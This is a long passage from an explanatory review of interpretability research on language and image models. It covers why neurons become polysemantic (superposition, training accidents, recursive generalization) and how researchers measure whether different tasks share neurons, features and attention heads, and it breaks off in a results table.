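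A ReLU neuron couldn't store the antipodal pair on its own anyway. It would turn −1 into zero and lose the second feature. (A neuron whose activation can be negative could represent one feature when positive and another when negative.)

Elhage and colleagues therefore added a ReLU to the hidden layer as well:

h = ReLU(Wx)

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

*Toy Models of Superposition* used networks with ten features and five neurons. Networks this small often got stuck in poor solutions, so each one reported is the best of 1,000 trained. Every neuron represented a single feature when each feature was on at least half the time, but some neurons represented several when features were rarer. For example, when features were on between 20% and 50% of the time, the three most important features still had a neuron each, and the other two neurons represented three features between them.

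A simplified version of this code uses features A, B and C, each either 0 or 1:

h₁ = ReLU(A + B − C)

h₂ = ReLU(A − B + C)

A activates both neurons, B activates only the first, and C activates only the second. The output layer can then recover all three:

A′ = ReLU(h₁ + h₂ − 1), B′ = ReLU(h₁ − h₂), C′ = ReLU(h₂ − h₁)

This is exact when at most one feature is on. If B and C are on together, they cancel and both neurons stay at zero. The first neuron is polysemantic because it responds to both A and B, and only the second neuron's activation shows which of them is present.

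Copying features is an odd test for this network because the hidden ReLU only makes the task harder. Elhage and colleagues also trained networks to calculate absolute values, a task for which the ReLU is useful. Two neurons can calculate |x| exactly, as ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), so a network with 40 neurons can do this for only 20 of 100 features. When the features were common, each neuron again served a single feature. When they were rare, they shared neurons, and the network calculated approximate absolute values for more of them.

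In between, many neurons had one *primary* feature with a large weight and several *secondary* features with small weights. Nearly all of such a neuron's strongest activations would come from its primary feature, while its weaker ones would come from a mixture. Researchers had already described neurons in real language models this way. A neuron like this can appear to represent a single feature if one examines only the text that activates it most.

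In one of these networks, a polysemantic neuron had input weights of 2 and −½ for two features and output weights of ½ and 2. Each feature came out at the right size, since 2 × ½ = 1 and ½ × 2 = 1. But when the first feature was 1, the neuron also added 2 × 2 = 4 to the output for the second. The leak in the other direction was only ½ × ½ = ¼. The network learned to cancel the large leak with a second neuron, which strongly inhibited the second output whenever the leak would have occurred. The final ReLU then turned the resulting negative number into zero.

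A network can calculate only a limited amount this way. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* reports that the number of features a layer can store grows exponentially with its width if only a few are active at once. Calculating new features takes more neurons. In one family of tasks, where the network must detect many specified pairs of features, the number of pairs it can detect grows more slowly than the square of the width, assuming fixed depth and numerical precision.

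These experiments show that training can produce superposition, and that superposition can produce polysemantic neurons. They don't establish that superposition caused the polysemantic neurons in any real network, where nobody has a list of the true features. Elhage and colleagues said it was very unclear which results would generalize.

### Accidents of training

A neuron can also end up representing two features when there are enough neurons for each feature to have its own. Lecomte and colleagues call this *incidental* polysemanticity in *What Causes Polysemanticity?*. *Incidental polysemanticity*, a preliminary report on the work, explains how it happens in a toy model similar to the first one above. The hidden layer has at least as many neurons as there are features, each training input contains exactly one feature, and the loss includes a penalty on the total size of the hidden activations.

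Every feature begins with small random weights on all the neurons. The reconstruction error increases each weight in proportion to its current size, while the penalty reduces every weight at the same fixed rate. Large weights therefore grow and small ones shrink to zero. By the end, each feature has only one neuron left, usually the one with the largest initial weight for it.

With m neurons, the chance that two given features have the same winning neuron is 1/m. What happens next depends on the signs of their weights. If the signs match, each feature triggers the other's output, and the resulting error drives at least one of them off the neuron. If the signs are opposite, the features form an antipodal pair. The output ReLU removes the interference, so nothing in training separates them. Opposite signs occur half the time, and n features form n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so the expected number of shared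 neurons is

n(n − 1)/2 × 1/(2m) ≈ n²/4m

For 256 features, the formula predicts about 64 shared neurons in a layer of 256 neurons and about 4 in a layer of 4,096. Experiments across this range of widths agreed well with it. The layer would need more than 16,000 neurons, or about 64 per feature, for the expected number of shared neurons to fall below one.

The final weights are the same antipodal pairs that superposition produces, but here the network gains nothing from them. Someone who looked only at a shared neuron in the finished network couldn't tell whether it was shared because there were too few neurons for each feature to have its own or because of the starting weights.

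Such accidents are unusually harmless in the toy model, however, because two features never occur together in training, so sharing a neuron never causes an error. If they sometimes occurred together, an antipodal pair would cause errors, and there would be some pressure in training to separate them. Victor Lecomte and colleagues acknowledged that the result depends on this assumption, but argued that most unrelated features rarely occur together in practice. They also acknowledged that few modern networks use this kind of penalty. *What Causes Polysemanticity?* adds that noise in the neurons can have a similar effect, so the penalty is not the only possible cause.

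### Mixed neurons without superposition

A neuron can respond to several features even if a layer has no more features than neurons and all the features' directions are perpendicular. In the earlier two-neuron example, each neuron responds to both the feature with weights (1, 1) and the one with weights (1, −1), although rotating the axes by 45° would give each feature its own axis. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* defines superposition as requiring overlapping directions, so these features are not in superposition. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) also distinguishes superposition from polysemantic neurons, treating it as a possible cause of some of them.

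It is less clear why training would leave features at an angle to the neurons, since the activation function often makes it useful to line them up, as in the toy models with a hidden ReLU. But training finds solutions that are good enough, and these don't always line up each feature with a neuron.

Sometimes the calculation itself requires mixing. Suppose a layer has to multiply two numbers, a and b, and its activation function squares its input. It can use the identity

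ab = ¼[(a + b)² − (a − b)²]

A neuron can respond to several features because it is part of a calculation that combines them. For example, if one neuron calculates (a + b)² and another calculates (a − b)², subtracting the second output from the first gives 4ab, which is proportional to the product of a and b. Someone studying either neuron alone might call it polysemantic, since it responds to both a and b. A wider layer wouldn't make these mixed neurons unnecessary, because this way of calculating the product depends on combining a and b before squaring.

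Features can also be curved. If a network represents the months of the year as points on a circle, it needs two dimensions, and a neuron whose weights pick out one side of the circle will respond to several neighbouring months. That pattern is easy to recognize with months, but it might look arbitrary if the circle represented something less familiar.

Finally, a neuron may have a single meaning that nobody has thought of. If a neuron responded to the Summer Olympics, US presidential elections and 29 February, a researcher could easily record three unrelated meanings, when the neuron was responding to years divisible by four.

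Because of these possibilities, the number of polysemantic neurons isn't a reliable measure of superposition. A long list of interpretable SAE features isn't sufficient evidence of superposition either, since SAEs can produce such a list even for a random network. Demonstrating superposition would require showing that a layer holds more recoverable features than it has dimensions.

### Growth into related meanings

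The most recent explanation is that many apparently polysemantic neurons are much more coherent than they look. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, 2026) describes a process called *recursive generalization*, in which a neuron keeps extending to new meanings close to those it already has. One language-model neuron began by detecting the letters "iy", then extended to "diy", and later to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". The first and last meanings look unrelated unless one knows about the "diy" step.

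Nick Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, co-wrote *Zoom In*, the essay that made polysemantic neurons well known. The new essay argues that the field, Cammarata included, misread the original evidence. It is informal by its own description, presents its account as a "working hypothesis", and leaves some of its results on language models to a companion paper.

Much of the argument concerns InceptionV1, the image-recognition network studied in *Zoom In*. At first, researchers could interpret almost none of the neurons in its last layer. Cammarata blames flaws in the architecture and says weak interpretability tools made the problem worse. Cammarata retrained InceptionV1 using later techniques that help deep layers learn better, keeping its size and training data the same. In the new version, 99–100% of the neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret.

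This is hard to explain by a lack of room. The new network had no more room and learned from the same images, so if superposition had caused the mixed neurons, we would expect many to remain. The result is easier to explain if the old architecture learned badly. But that need not mean recursive generalization, because a design that trains better might also remove mixed neurons that were accidents of training.

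Cammarata also trained versions of the network across a 300-fold range of sizes and found all of them broadly legible. Neurons in the smaller versions represented broader concepts rather than combining unrelated ones. For example, smaller versions had a single neuron for many kinds of car, while larger versions had neurons for particular kinds. This matters for superposition because mixtures of unrelated features should be most common where neurons are scarce.

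The toy models could not have produced this pattern. Their features vary in how often they occur, alone or together, but no feature resembles another. In photographs, a hatchback looks much more like a saloon than like a cat, so a network short of neurons can save room by treating similar things alike. Most of the toy experiments leave out this option. Elhage and colleagues came closest to it when they trained a network on pairs of features that always occurred together. If the features were common enough, the network stored one combined direction for each pair.

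The essay also reinterprets the circuit that introduced many researchers to superposition. Cammarata and Chris Olah found it in InceptionV1 in 2019. A car feature seemed to spread into a set of dog neurons in the next layer. They took this to mean that the network was storing "car" as a combination of neurons that had other functions, and that later neurons could recover it from that combination. Cammarata now says that no later neuron reads the combination and that the connections reflect ordinary generalization and composition. According to the essay, the two showed no other circuit of this kind, and Cammarata knows of none published since.

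If this rereading is right, it removes a famous example of superposition but doesn't show that superposition is absent elsewhere. Cammarata retrained the original architecture, which again produced messy deep layers, and followed the development of the neurons that were hardest to interpret. They seemed to grow too far into neighbouring meanings rather than collect random ones. This is the most direct evidence for recursive generalization because it concerns how the neurons became mixed, not only how they ended up. But it depends on one researcher's judgement of which meanings are neighbours.

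Some evidence suggests that InceptionV1's neurons don't account for all its features. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) applied sparse autoencoders to the original network's early layers, which contain some of the best-understood neurons in any network, including detectors for curves at particular angles. The autoencoders found more curve detectors, filling gaps in the set that researchers had found by studying neurons, and split some polysemantic neurons into cleaner parts. This is consistent with superposition, but also with features that are merely at an angle to the neuron axes. For instance, a curve at an intermediate angle might activate the detectors for the angles on either side.

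Results from an image classifier may also apply only partly to language models. Language contains an enormous number of rare features, such as the names of obscure people, and the toy models share neurons most when features are many and rare. Cammarata's preliminary estimate is that about 90% of neurons in one language model have one main function, counting positive and negative activations separately. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, found that neurons contribute two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. Even if those figures hold up, they cover only neurons, and superposition can also occur in the residual stream.

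### Interference in a small language model

In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) looked for harmful side effects of superposition in a real but very small transformer. It has one layer, a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens and a residual stream with 256 dimensions. They assumed that such models use superposition.

The simplest part of the model to study is the direct path from the current token to the prediction of the next one. Each input token and each possible output token has a vector of 256 numbers. The dot product of the two vectors is how much the input token adds to the output token's logit. Turner and colleagues call this a *virtual weight*, because the model doesn't store it as a separate number. There are nearly 17 million pairs of tokens but only about 2 million numbers in the vectors, so training can't set each virtual weight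 independently. Changing the vector for "IN" to promote one continuation will usually change its effect on others.

One result is an odd connection from the token "IN". The model can complete the word "ACETYLCHOLINE" by predicting that "E" follows "IN". Yet on the direct path, the token that "IN" promotes most is "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. Whenever this virtual weight affects a prediction, it makes the prediction worse. Turner and colleagues call such connections *interference weights*, meaning connections through the residual stream that are either irrelevant or harmful to what the model does.

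They measured each virtual weight in two ways. Its *effectiveness* is an estimate of how much the model's predictions would change without it. Its *helpfulness* is how much the loss would rise without it, so a harmful weight has negative helpfulness. The weight from "IN" to "utions" was about a thousandth as effective as the most effective weights from the same token. Other paths through the model reliably override it, so a weight can be large and still do little damage.

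To cover the whole model, they replaced the MLP layer with a *transcoder*, a network that learns to imitate the layer using a dictionary of 4,096 features. The resulting model had about 331 million virtual weights connecting tokens, positions, features and logits, compared with 2.9 million parameters in the original. Removing the least effective 70% of these weights raised the loss by only 0.01 nats (the unit of the loss), and removing 85% raised it by less than 0.1. Nearly all of the most effective weights were helpful.

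But many of the remaining weights mattered. In a random sample, 47.6% had positive average helpfulness, so removing the interference would still leave tens of millions of connections for a single-layer model. Turner and colleagues suspect that they haven't found the best units for describing the model. For example, if it groups tokens by language or part of speech, a few connections between groups might replace many between individual tokens.

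The "utions" example is strong evidence of interference because it doesn't depend on a learned dictionary. The tokens at both ends of the connection are known, and the training data show that the connection is never useful. However, the model's loss was still falling when training stopped, so some harmful weights might have shrunk with more training, although the limit of 256 dimensions would have remained.

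However, this example involves the residual stream, not the neurons of the MLP layer. The residual stream has far fewer dimensions than there are tokens, so overlapping directions are expected there. Turner and colleagues did assume that the MLP neurons were polysemantic, which is why they used a transcoder, but their experiment didn't test that assumption. Their result is therefore compatible with Cammarata's claim about neurons. A model's neurons could have mostly coherent meanings even if their outputs interfere with one another in the residual stream.

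### Telling the explanations apart

Changing the width of a layer is the most obvious way to test these explanations. If sharing is accidental, doubling the number of neurons should halve the number that are shared, according to the formula n²/4m. If neurons mix features because the calculation requires it, extra width should make little difference. If neurons expand to cover related meanings, wider layers should have neurons that respond to narrower versions of the same concepts, as Cammarata reports for InceptionV1.

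If superposition explains why features share neurons, the sharing should disappear once a model has room for every feature worth representing, but it may hardly fall before then. In toy models with 400 features and 30 hidden dimensions, Elhage and colleagues found that doubling the number of dimensions doubled the number of features the network learned, so the number of features per dimension stayed the same. A language model with very many rare features to learn could behave the same way. Finding polysemantic neurons in a much wider model would therefore not be evidence against superposition, but finding a very narrow model whose neurons never mix unrelated features would be.

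Researchers can also save copies of a network during training to see when each meaning appears. An accidentally shared neuron should have unusually large weights for both features from the start, while a neuron formed by recursive generalization should acquire its meanings one at a time, each close to an earlier one. Repeating the training from different random weights would also help tell these explanations apart, because the same accidental pair of features would rarely share a neuron twice, while related meanings should do so repeatedly. Some pairs in superposition might also recur, since which features occur together influences which ones share a neuron.

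As a more active intervention, *Incidental polysemanticity* suggests copying a neuron that has two features, halving the output weights of both copies so that the network behaves as before, adding a little noise to their input weights, and continuing training. If the sharing was an accident, the copies might diverge until each had one feature. But copying also gives the network an extra neuron, so the same result could occur if the features had shared a neuron for lack of room. A fairer test would remove an unused neuron at the same time.

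Whether a neuron's meanings are related is the hardest thing to measure. Weak activations are the best place to look, because the toy models predict that they will be the most mixed. Cammarata gives the example of a neuron for the *Titanic*, whose weaker activations include stories of other voyages and steam engines of the period. That looks like growth into related meanings, but people easily find links between things they have been told are linked. A better test would show judges pairs of meanings from the same neuron and pairs from different neurons, without saying which were which. The judges should rate the same-neuron pairs as much more closely related if neurons grow into related meanings, but should see little difference if superposition is the main cause.

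## How one feature brings several tasks onto the same neurons

Two tasks can depend on the same neuron for three reasons. They may use the same feature, so that every neuron in the feature's group matters for both. They may use related features whose groups share a core of neurons, like those for Monday and Friday. Or they may use unrelated features whose groups happen to include the same neuron, which could result from superposition or an accident of training. A list of the neurons that matter for each task doesn't show which reason applies.

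### An invented example

Suppose a layer has six neurons and three features. (The example is invented, and real layers have thousands of neurons.) The neurons with substantial weights in each feature are:

f₁ = {1, 2, 3}, f₂ = {3, 4, 5}, f₃ = {5, 6}

Suppose also that a neuron matters for a task whenever it belongs to a feature that the task uses. Task A uses f₁ and f₂, so it depends on neurons 1 to 5. Task B uses f₂ and f₃, so it depends on neurons 3 to 6. Their Jaccard overlap is

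J(A, B) = |{3, 4, 5}| / |{1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6}| = 3/6

The three shared neurons are exactly the members of f₂, so the shared feature accounts for all of the overlap.

Now take two simpler tasks. Task C uses only f₁ and task D uses only f₂:

J(C, D) = |{3}| / |{1, 2, 3, 4, 5}| = 1/5

These tasks have no feature in common and overlap only because neuron 3 belongs to both groups. Neuron 3 may be the common core of f₁ and f₂ if their meanings are related, or the overlap may be a coincidence if they aren't. We can't tell which from the groups alone.

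The size of an overlap is a poor guide to whether two tasks share a feature. Suppose that task A instead used one large feature, {1, 2, 3, 4, 5}, and task B used another, {3, 4, 5, 6}. The two lists of neurons, and their Jaccard overlap of 3/6, would be the same as before, but the tasks would share no feature. Conversely, if two tasks share a feature of three neurons and each also depends on 50 neurons of its own, their overlap is only 3/103, or about 3%.

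Someone who knew the features could split the overlap by counting the shared neurons that belong to a feature both tasks use. All three neurons shared by tasks A and B belong to such a feature, but the one neuron shared by C and D does not. In a real model, though, the count would depend on how the researcher found the features, because different methods divide the same activations differently.

### Tests that separate the causes

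Researchers can also study the shared neuron itself, starting with what it adds to the residual stream. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron as a "context-gated steering vector". A steering vector is a fixed vector that researchers add to the residual stream to push a model's output in some direction, much as a neuron adds its output vector.

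A neuron that matters for two tasks adds or subtracts a multiple of the same vector in both, so comparing what it adds doesn't show which part of the vector each task depends on. Suppose neuron 3 promotes both the names of days and musical terms. A researcher could remove the part of its output vector that promotes the names of days, as Avrahamy and colleagues did with their vocabulary channels, and test tasks C and D. If both get worse, they depend on the same part. If only task C gets worse, and removing the musical part instead makes only task D worse, the tasks share a neuron but depend on different parts of its output vector.

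The other test is to find which later components read the neuron's output. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, used a method for this called *path patching*. It needs two inputs with different answers. For example, a story about Matthew and Robert might end "Robert gave a ring to" in one version and "Matthew gave a ring to" in the other. To measure how much a *sender* affects the answer through one particular *receiver*, a researcher runs the model four times:

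1. Run it on the first input and record every activation.
2. Run it on the second input and record every activation.
3. Run it on the second input again, but give the sender its activation from the first. Hold the later components at their recorded values, except for the receiver, which recomputes its output.
4. Run it on the second input once more, changing only the receiver's output to the value from step 3, and measure how the logits of the two answers change.

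Merullo and colleagues applied this to attention heads and let the MLP layers recompute throughout, but the sender could also be a neuron. Repeating the procedure with many receivers would give a list, for each task, of the receivers that carry the neuron's important effects. If the lists match, the neuron probably has the same role in both tasks.

In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) trace which earlier neurons drive each neuron in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open language model, and how later neurons use its output. They group the results into *modes*, and report that most neurons have either one mode or one that accounts for nearly all of the neuron's causal effect. Two tasks that depend on such a neuron would usually use it in the same way, even if the texts that activate it look unrelated. But some neurons have several important modes, and two tasks could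 use one of those neurons in different ways.

Before running any of these tests, one should rule out two duller explanations. The tasks may simply contain the same words. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) separates overlap due to a word's form from overlap due to its meaning by comparing four kinds of sentence pair. The target words in a pair can be the same or different, and so can their senses. "Bank" in a sentence about rivers and "bank" in one about money, for instance, have the same form and different senses. With O for the average neuron overlap in each kind of pair, the measure is

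R = [O(same word, different sense) − O(different word, same sense)] / [O(same word, same sense) − O(different word, different sense)]

R is above zero if the form of the word contributes more overlap than its meaning, and 1 if the form accounts for all the overlap. Minimal pairs like those Han and colleagues used partly guard against overlap caused by form, because a neuron that responds the same way to a word in both inputs scores zero.

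The tasks may also have the same kind of answer. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) acknowledges this problem in its comparison of two tasks that are both answered "yes" or "no". The attention heads they share might help the model weigh evidence, or only help it turn a conclusion into one of those two words. Rewriting one task to require a different kind of answer would help distinguish these possibilities.

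### A neuron for "John"

Shone and Dunlap found that neuron 2760 in layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct adds "John" both in a prompt about John the Ripper, a password-cracking tool, and in a prompt about the author of the fourth Gospel. An automated description of the texts that activate this neuron doesn't mention John. Someone who looked only at what activates the neuron, and not at its output, might therefore think its role in both prompts was a coincidence.

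Even the neuron's output vector is misleading without the sign of its activation. The model uses gating, and this neuron's activation is always negative when its gate is open. The neuron therefore promotes "John" by subtracting its output vector, so we would not expect "John" to be among the words that the vector itself promotes.

Of the three causes, this looks like a shared feature, roughly "the next word is John". The password and Gospel tasks have nothing else in common here, so two tasks can share a feature just because their answers happen to coincide, without sharing any knowledge or method. Suppressing the neuron to make the model worse at questions about hacking tools would also make "John" less likely in answers about the Bible.

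The effect might be small. Shone and Dunlap also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons. The example shows that the two prompts share a neuron that promotes "John", but not whether they share the whole group of neurons that do.

### Addition features outside arithmetic

The best evidence that several tasks share a feature because they need the same calculation comes from *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), a collection of case studies of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. The researchers replaced the model's MLP neurons with a *cross-layer transcoder*, a single transcoder for all the MLP layers, with 30 million features. For each prompt, they traced which features influenced other features and the answer. Because the replacement is imperfect, they then checked the results by changing the features' activity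 in the original model.

The model adds 36 and 59 along two paths at once. One path produces an estimate near 92. The other computes the last digit exactly, using features that act like entries in an addition table. One of these features is active when the model adds a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9, and it promotes later features for sums ending in 5. Together the paths give 95.

Lindsey and colleagues found that many of the other texts that activated the "6 + 9" feature contained no explicit sums. One was a table of astronomical measurements. A measurement began at minute 6 and the previous ones had lasted 38 or 39 minutes, so the model had reason to predict that it would end at minute 45. Another was a table of costs that rose by the same amount each month.

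The feature was even active in academic citations. In a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, it was active just before the year of publication. The first volume appeared in 1960, so adding a volume's number to 1959 gives its year, which for volume 36 is 1995. The text contains no plus sign and doesn't mention 1959. Five features from plain arithmetic were involved in predicting the year, along with two sets of features that represent when the journal began.

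To test whether the feature mattered, they replaced it with the one for "9 + 9". The predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998, matching the last digit of 9 + 9. Suppressing the original feature had only a weak direct effect on the answer, but a strong indirect effect through the later features for the sum. So the feature carries the same information in citations and in plain arithmetic, and the same kind of later feature uses it in both, which would be hard to explain as a coincidence.

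This evidence concerns the transcoder's features, though, which replace the model's own neurons. Lindsey and colleagues don't list which neurons do the same work in the original model. Many of the same neurons are probably involved in both citations and sums, because each neuron responds to a fixed direction in the residual stream. Confirming this would require comparing the neurons that matter for each task.

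Another of their examples shows that a shared feature needn't have the same effect everywhere. The model correctly completes "assert (4 + 5) * 3 ==" with 27. The features for "4 + 5" normally push the model to output 9, which is wrong here. Other features detect that the expression has a further step, and when these are active, the "4 + 5" features also activate later features that use 9 as an intermediate result. Two tasks can therefore share a feature even though different components read it. If path patching finds different readers for two tasks, the tasks may still use the same features.

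### Features shared between languages

Lindsey and colleagues also asked the model for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. They found features for smallness, opposites and largeness that all three languages shared, alongside features that tracked which language to answer in.

How much the languages share depends on whether one counts all active features or only the influential ones. Of the 27 features classed as multilingual, 20 were active on all three prompts, but only 10 were influential enough to remain in the simplified diagram of the calculation for every prompt. Similarly, the neurons active during both of two tasks can far outnumber those that matter for both answers.

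The researchers tested the shared features by swapping them for others. When they replaced the features for opposites with features for synonyms, the model gave a synonym in each language, even though both sets of features came from English prompts. Replacing the features for "small" with those for "hot" produced the opposite of "hot" in the right language. Changing the language features changed the language of the answer and left the rest of the request intact. The experiments support the idea that the three versions of the task use the same features, but the changes were large. To get synonyms, the researchers had to make the new features six times as active as they are on a real request for a synonym, though the swap began to work at about four times.

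They also measured overlap more broadly, using paragraphs on many topics and their French and Chinese translations. For each pair of languages, they calculated the Jaccard overlap between the features active in the two versions of a paragraph and compared it with the overlap between unrelated paragraphs in the same two languages. Features in the first and last layers were mostly specific to one language, while those in the middle layers were much more often common to both. Claude 3.5 Haiku shared a larger proportion of features between languages than a smaller model did, especially when the languages had different writing systems.

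This is more systematic than the individual examples because the researchers didn't pick features that looked interesting. But it measures activity rather than importance, and translations are an easy case because a paragraph and its translation have the same meaning, so a model with good general representations should treat them alike. The addition feature is a more surprising result because arithmetic and journal citations are a less likely pair.

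### Attention heads that serve two tasks

Researchers first studied shared parts in components larger than neurons. Merullo and colleagues compared two tasks in GPT2-Medium. In one, the model reads a story that names two people and has to complete a sentence such as "Robert gave a ring to" with the other person's name. In the other, the prompt lists three objects and their colours, such as a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, and asks for the colour of one of them.

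Both tasks require the model to find a repeated word and then copy the right word from earlier in the text, though the sentences look quite different. In the name task, some attention heads detect that "Robert" occurs twice. *Inhibition heads* then direct later *mover heads* away from the repeated name, and the mover heads copy the remaining one. In the colour task, the model also detects the repeated word, "pencil", but *content gatherer heads* direct the mover heads towards the right colour instead of away from the wrong ones.

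Merullo and colleagues took the most important 2% of heads for each task. Of the 32 heads in either set, 25 (78%) were in both. Four were important only for the names task: three inhibition heads and one head that lowers the logit of the repeated name. The other three were content gatherers important only for the colours task.

GPT2-Medium was good at the names task but answered only 49.6% of the colour questions correctly. The inhibition heads were active on these questions, but they spread their effect over all the colours, and replacing their output with output from another prompt slightly improved the results. Merullo and colleagues forced these heads, and the head that lowers the logit of the repeated name, to attend to the two wrong colours. Accuracy rose to 93.7%, with no new mistakes. The mover heads then paid less attention to the wrong colours, as the names task had suggested.

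The intervention shows that the inhibition and mover heads can work together on either task. It doesn't show that the model normally uses them together for colours, because the researchers had to know the right answer to choose which colours to suppress. The inhibition heads were also active on the colour questions without helping the model answer them, so activity during a task isn't enough to show that the model uses a component for that task.

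A more recent objection is that two tasks may share components because nearly every task needs them. Li and Subramani found that circuits made of whole attention heads and MLP layers overlap heavily even for unrelated tasks, such as addition and exam questions. In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 components appeared in the circuits for all six of their tasks. Fourteen were MLP layers and three were attention heads, one of which attended mostly to the marker at the beginning of the text. We can infer little about how two tasks work from a shared MLP layer, because each layer has thousands of neurons and the tasks could use different ones.

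This weakens the case for treating 78% overlap as proof of a common method, but doesn't defeat it. The circuits that Merullo and colleagues compared contained only attention heads, so MLP layers can't explain the result. They also noted that the circuit for a third task shares essentially no heads with the names circuit, though that comparison was in GPT-2 Small, a smaller model. In that task, the model completes a sentence such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with two digits greater than 32. The experiment with the inhibition heads also tested how components interact, which the overlap percentage doesn't measure.

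### The same component with different effects

A shared attention head may also do different things in different tasks. *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* (2026) studied heads that help represent which task a prompt calls for. On average, 73% of the heads for a task were the same across different styles of prompt, and they produced the same outputs. Different tasks could also share a head, but its output often differed between them.

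Mohapatra and Bassett (2026), in *Task Context Shapes Component Roles in Language Models*, gave Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-14B prompts that state whether each of three arrows between named points is present. The statements are followed by a question about either the first arrow or the second, so the task changes while the facts stay the same. They averaged the difference in early activations between the two versions. When they added this average difference to the activations for a question about the first arrow, both models answered as if the question were about the second on all 512 prompts where the two questions had opposite answers. Random changes at the same point in the model did not change the answers.

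The edit also changed what individual attention heads responded to, even though the words of the prompt stayed the same. In one late head in each model, the share of the response that depended on the second arrow rose by 97 percentage points in Gemma and 92 in Qwen.

An attention head can write vectors in many directions, so it can pass on different facts in different tasks, whereas a neuron has only one output vector. Even if a head carries different information in two tasks, a neuron may not be able to do so to the same extent.

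A further experiment bears more directly on neurons because it held the output of the shared component constant. Mohapatra and Bassett used versions of the two models that they had trained further on questions about arrows, and asked whether two particular arrows were both present. They made the same change to one head's output with the second arrow present and with it absent. The first arrow could affect the answer only when the second was present, because otherwise the answer would be "false". The average squared response of a later head was larger when the second arrow was present, by a factor of 1.40 in Gemma and 1.53 in Qwen.

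So a component's effect depends on the state of the rest of the network, even when its output is identical. A neuron shared by two tasks could add exactly the same vector in both and still matter more for one of them. The experiment doesn't show whether this is because the tasks use different features or because later components respond differently to the same feature. Mohapatra and Bassett suggest comparing the features in each task to find out.

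### How often this happens

These examples establish that language models can use the same feature for several tasks. They don't show how often this happens, mainly because of how the researchers chose them. Merullo and colleagues chose the colour task because they suspected it would need a process like the one for names. Lindsey and colleagues call their case studies "existence proofs" and describe them as a biased sample. Their method gave satisfying insight on only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they published successes. Features with a clear meaning and a traceable effect are also the easiest to recognize in a new context, so the failures may include many tasks that share no features, or that share features nobody can yet interpret.

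Other tasks share much less. *Weight Patching* (2026) compared the most important attention heads and neurons for six instruction-following tasks in Llama models with 3, 8 and 13 billion parameters. Hardly any of these components were important for all or most of the tasks. Yet the models processed the tasks in similar stages, using different components for different tasks. Tasks can therefore share a method without depending on the same neurons, and the reverse is also possible.

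To estimate how common reuse is, researchers would have to choose tasks without regard to whether they seem alike, and count the pairs that share nothing as well as those that share something. For each pair, they would need to measure both the shared neurons and the shared features. So far, they have measured shared neurons on a much larger scale than shared features.

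## Measuring neuron overlap between tasks in language models

In the human brain, partly separate networks support language, formal reasoning, reasoning about physical objects and reasoning about other people. Han and colleagues asked whether language models have a similar division. They used 46 tasks, many more than the case studies of shared features cover.

### The tasks and the models

The tasks fall into four domains, one for each brain network. Eight test language, such as subject-verb agreement. Twenty test formal reasoning, which covers arithmetic, logic, computer code and simple algorithms. Nine test physical reasoning, such as judging whether an object will float. The other nine test social reasoning, such as inferring how someone feels after winning a competition.

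Each task has between about 200 and 2,700 minimal pairs. In one physical pair, a flashlight points at a piece of charcoal, which absorbs the light, or at a steel knife, which reflects it. Han and colleagues used a task with a given model only if the model got both versions right in at least 60% of the pairs, compared with 25% for guessing. They tested six open models with 24 to 123 billion parameters, and each passed between 35 and 46 of the tasks.

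Some pairs don't isolate the skill they are meant to test. In three of the four logic tasks, the premises stay the same and the question changes from "Which is right?" to "Which is wrong?" Neurons that help infer what follows from the premises could activate equally in both versions, in which case the method would miss them. Two of the physical tasks also reverse the question, for example by asking which object is harder to stack instead of easier.

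### Scoring every neuron

The smallest of the six models has about 1.3 million MLP neurons, so testing them one at a time would take 1.3 million runs for each pair. Han and colleagues therefore used attribution patching, in which the score of neuron i on one pair is

sᵢ = (zᵢ − zᵢ′) × ∂L/∂zᵢ

where zᵢ is the neuron's activation on the original input and zᵢ′ is its activation on the alternative. L measures how strongly the model prefers the original's correct answer to the alternative's, as a difference between their logits, and ∂L/∂zᵢ is the gradient.

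Suppose a neuron's activation is 3 for "The keys on the table ..." and 1 for "The key on the table ...", and its gradient is 0.2. Its score is (3 − 1) × 0.2 = 0.4, so lowering its activation from 3 to 1 should reduce the model's preference for "are" by about 0.4. The estimate assumes that L changes linearly with the activation, so it is less accurate for large changes.

For each task, Han and colleagues added up each neuron's scores over all the pairs and kept the top 0.1% of neurons, which is 1,311 to 2,523 depending on the model. They calculated the scores only at the last token before the answer, so the lists mostly reflect the final steps of each task. A neuron that detects the plural at the word "keys" but does nothing at the last token would be missing, even if the answer depended on it.

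### Overlap and damage

Han and colleagues calculated the Jaccard overlap between each pair of lists and averaged the results across models. The overlap was 12.9% for tasks in the same domain and 3.0% for tasks in different domains. When they shuffled the domain labels 10,000 times, a difference this large almost never appeared. The difference was significant in each of the six models.

They then tested whether the neurons on one task's list matter for other tasks. For instance, they could give the model a multiplication problem and replace the activations of the neurons on the addition list with their values from the paired multiplication problem, which has a different answer. If multiplication depends on those neurons, the model should get it wrong more often. They did this for all 2,070 ordered combinations of two tasks. Accuracy fell by an average of 25.9 percentage points when the tasks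 were from the same domain and 2.5 points when they weren't.

| Domain of the ablated neurons | Tasks | Overlap, same domain | Overlap, other domains | Accuracy drop, same domain | Accuracy drop, other domains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 8 | 9.9% | 1.0% | 20.4 points | 0.5 points |
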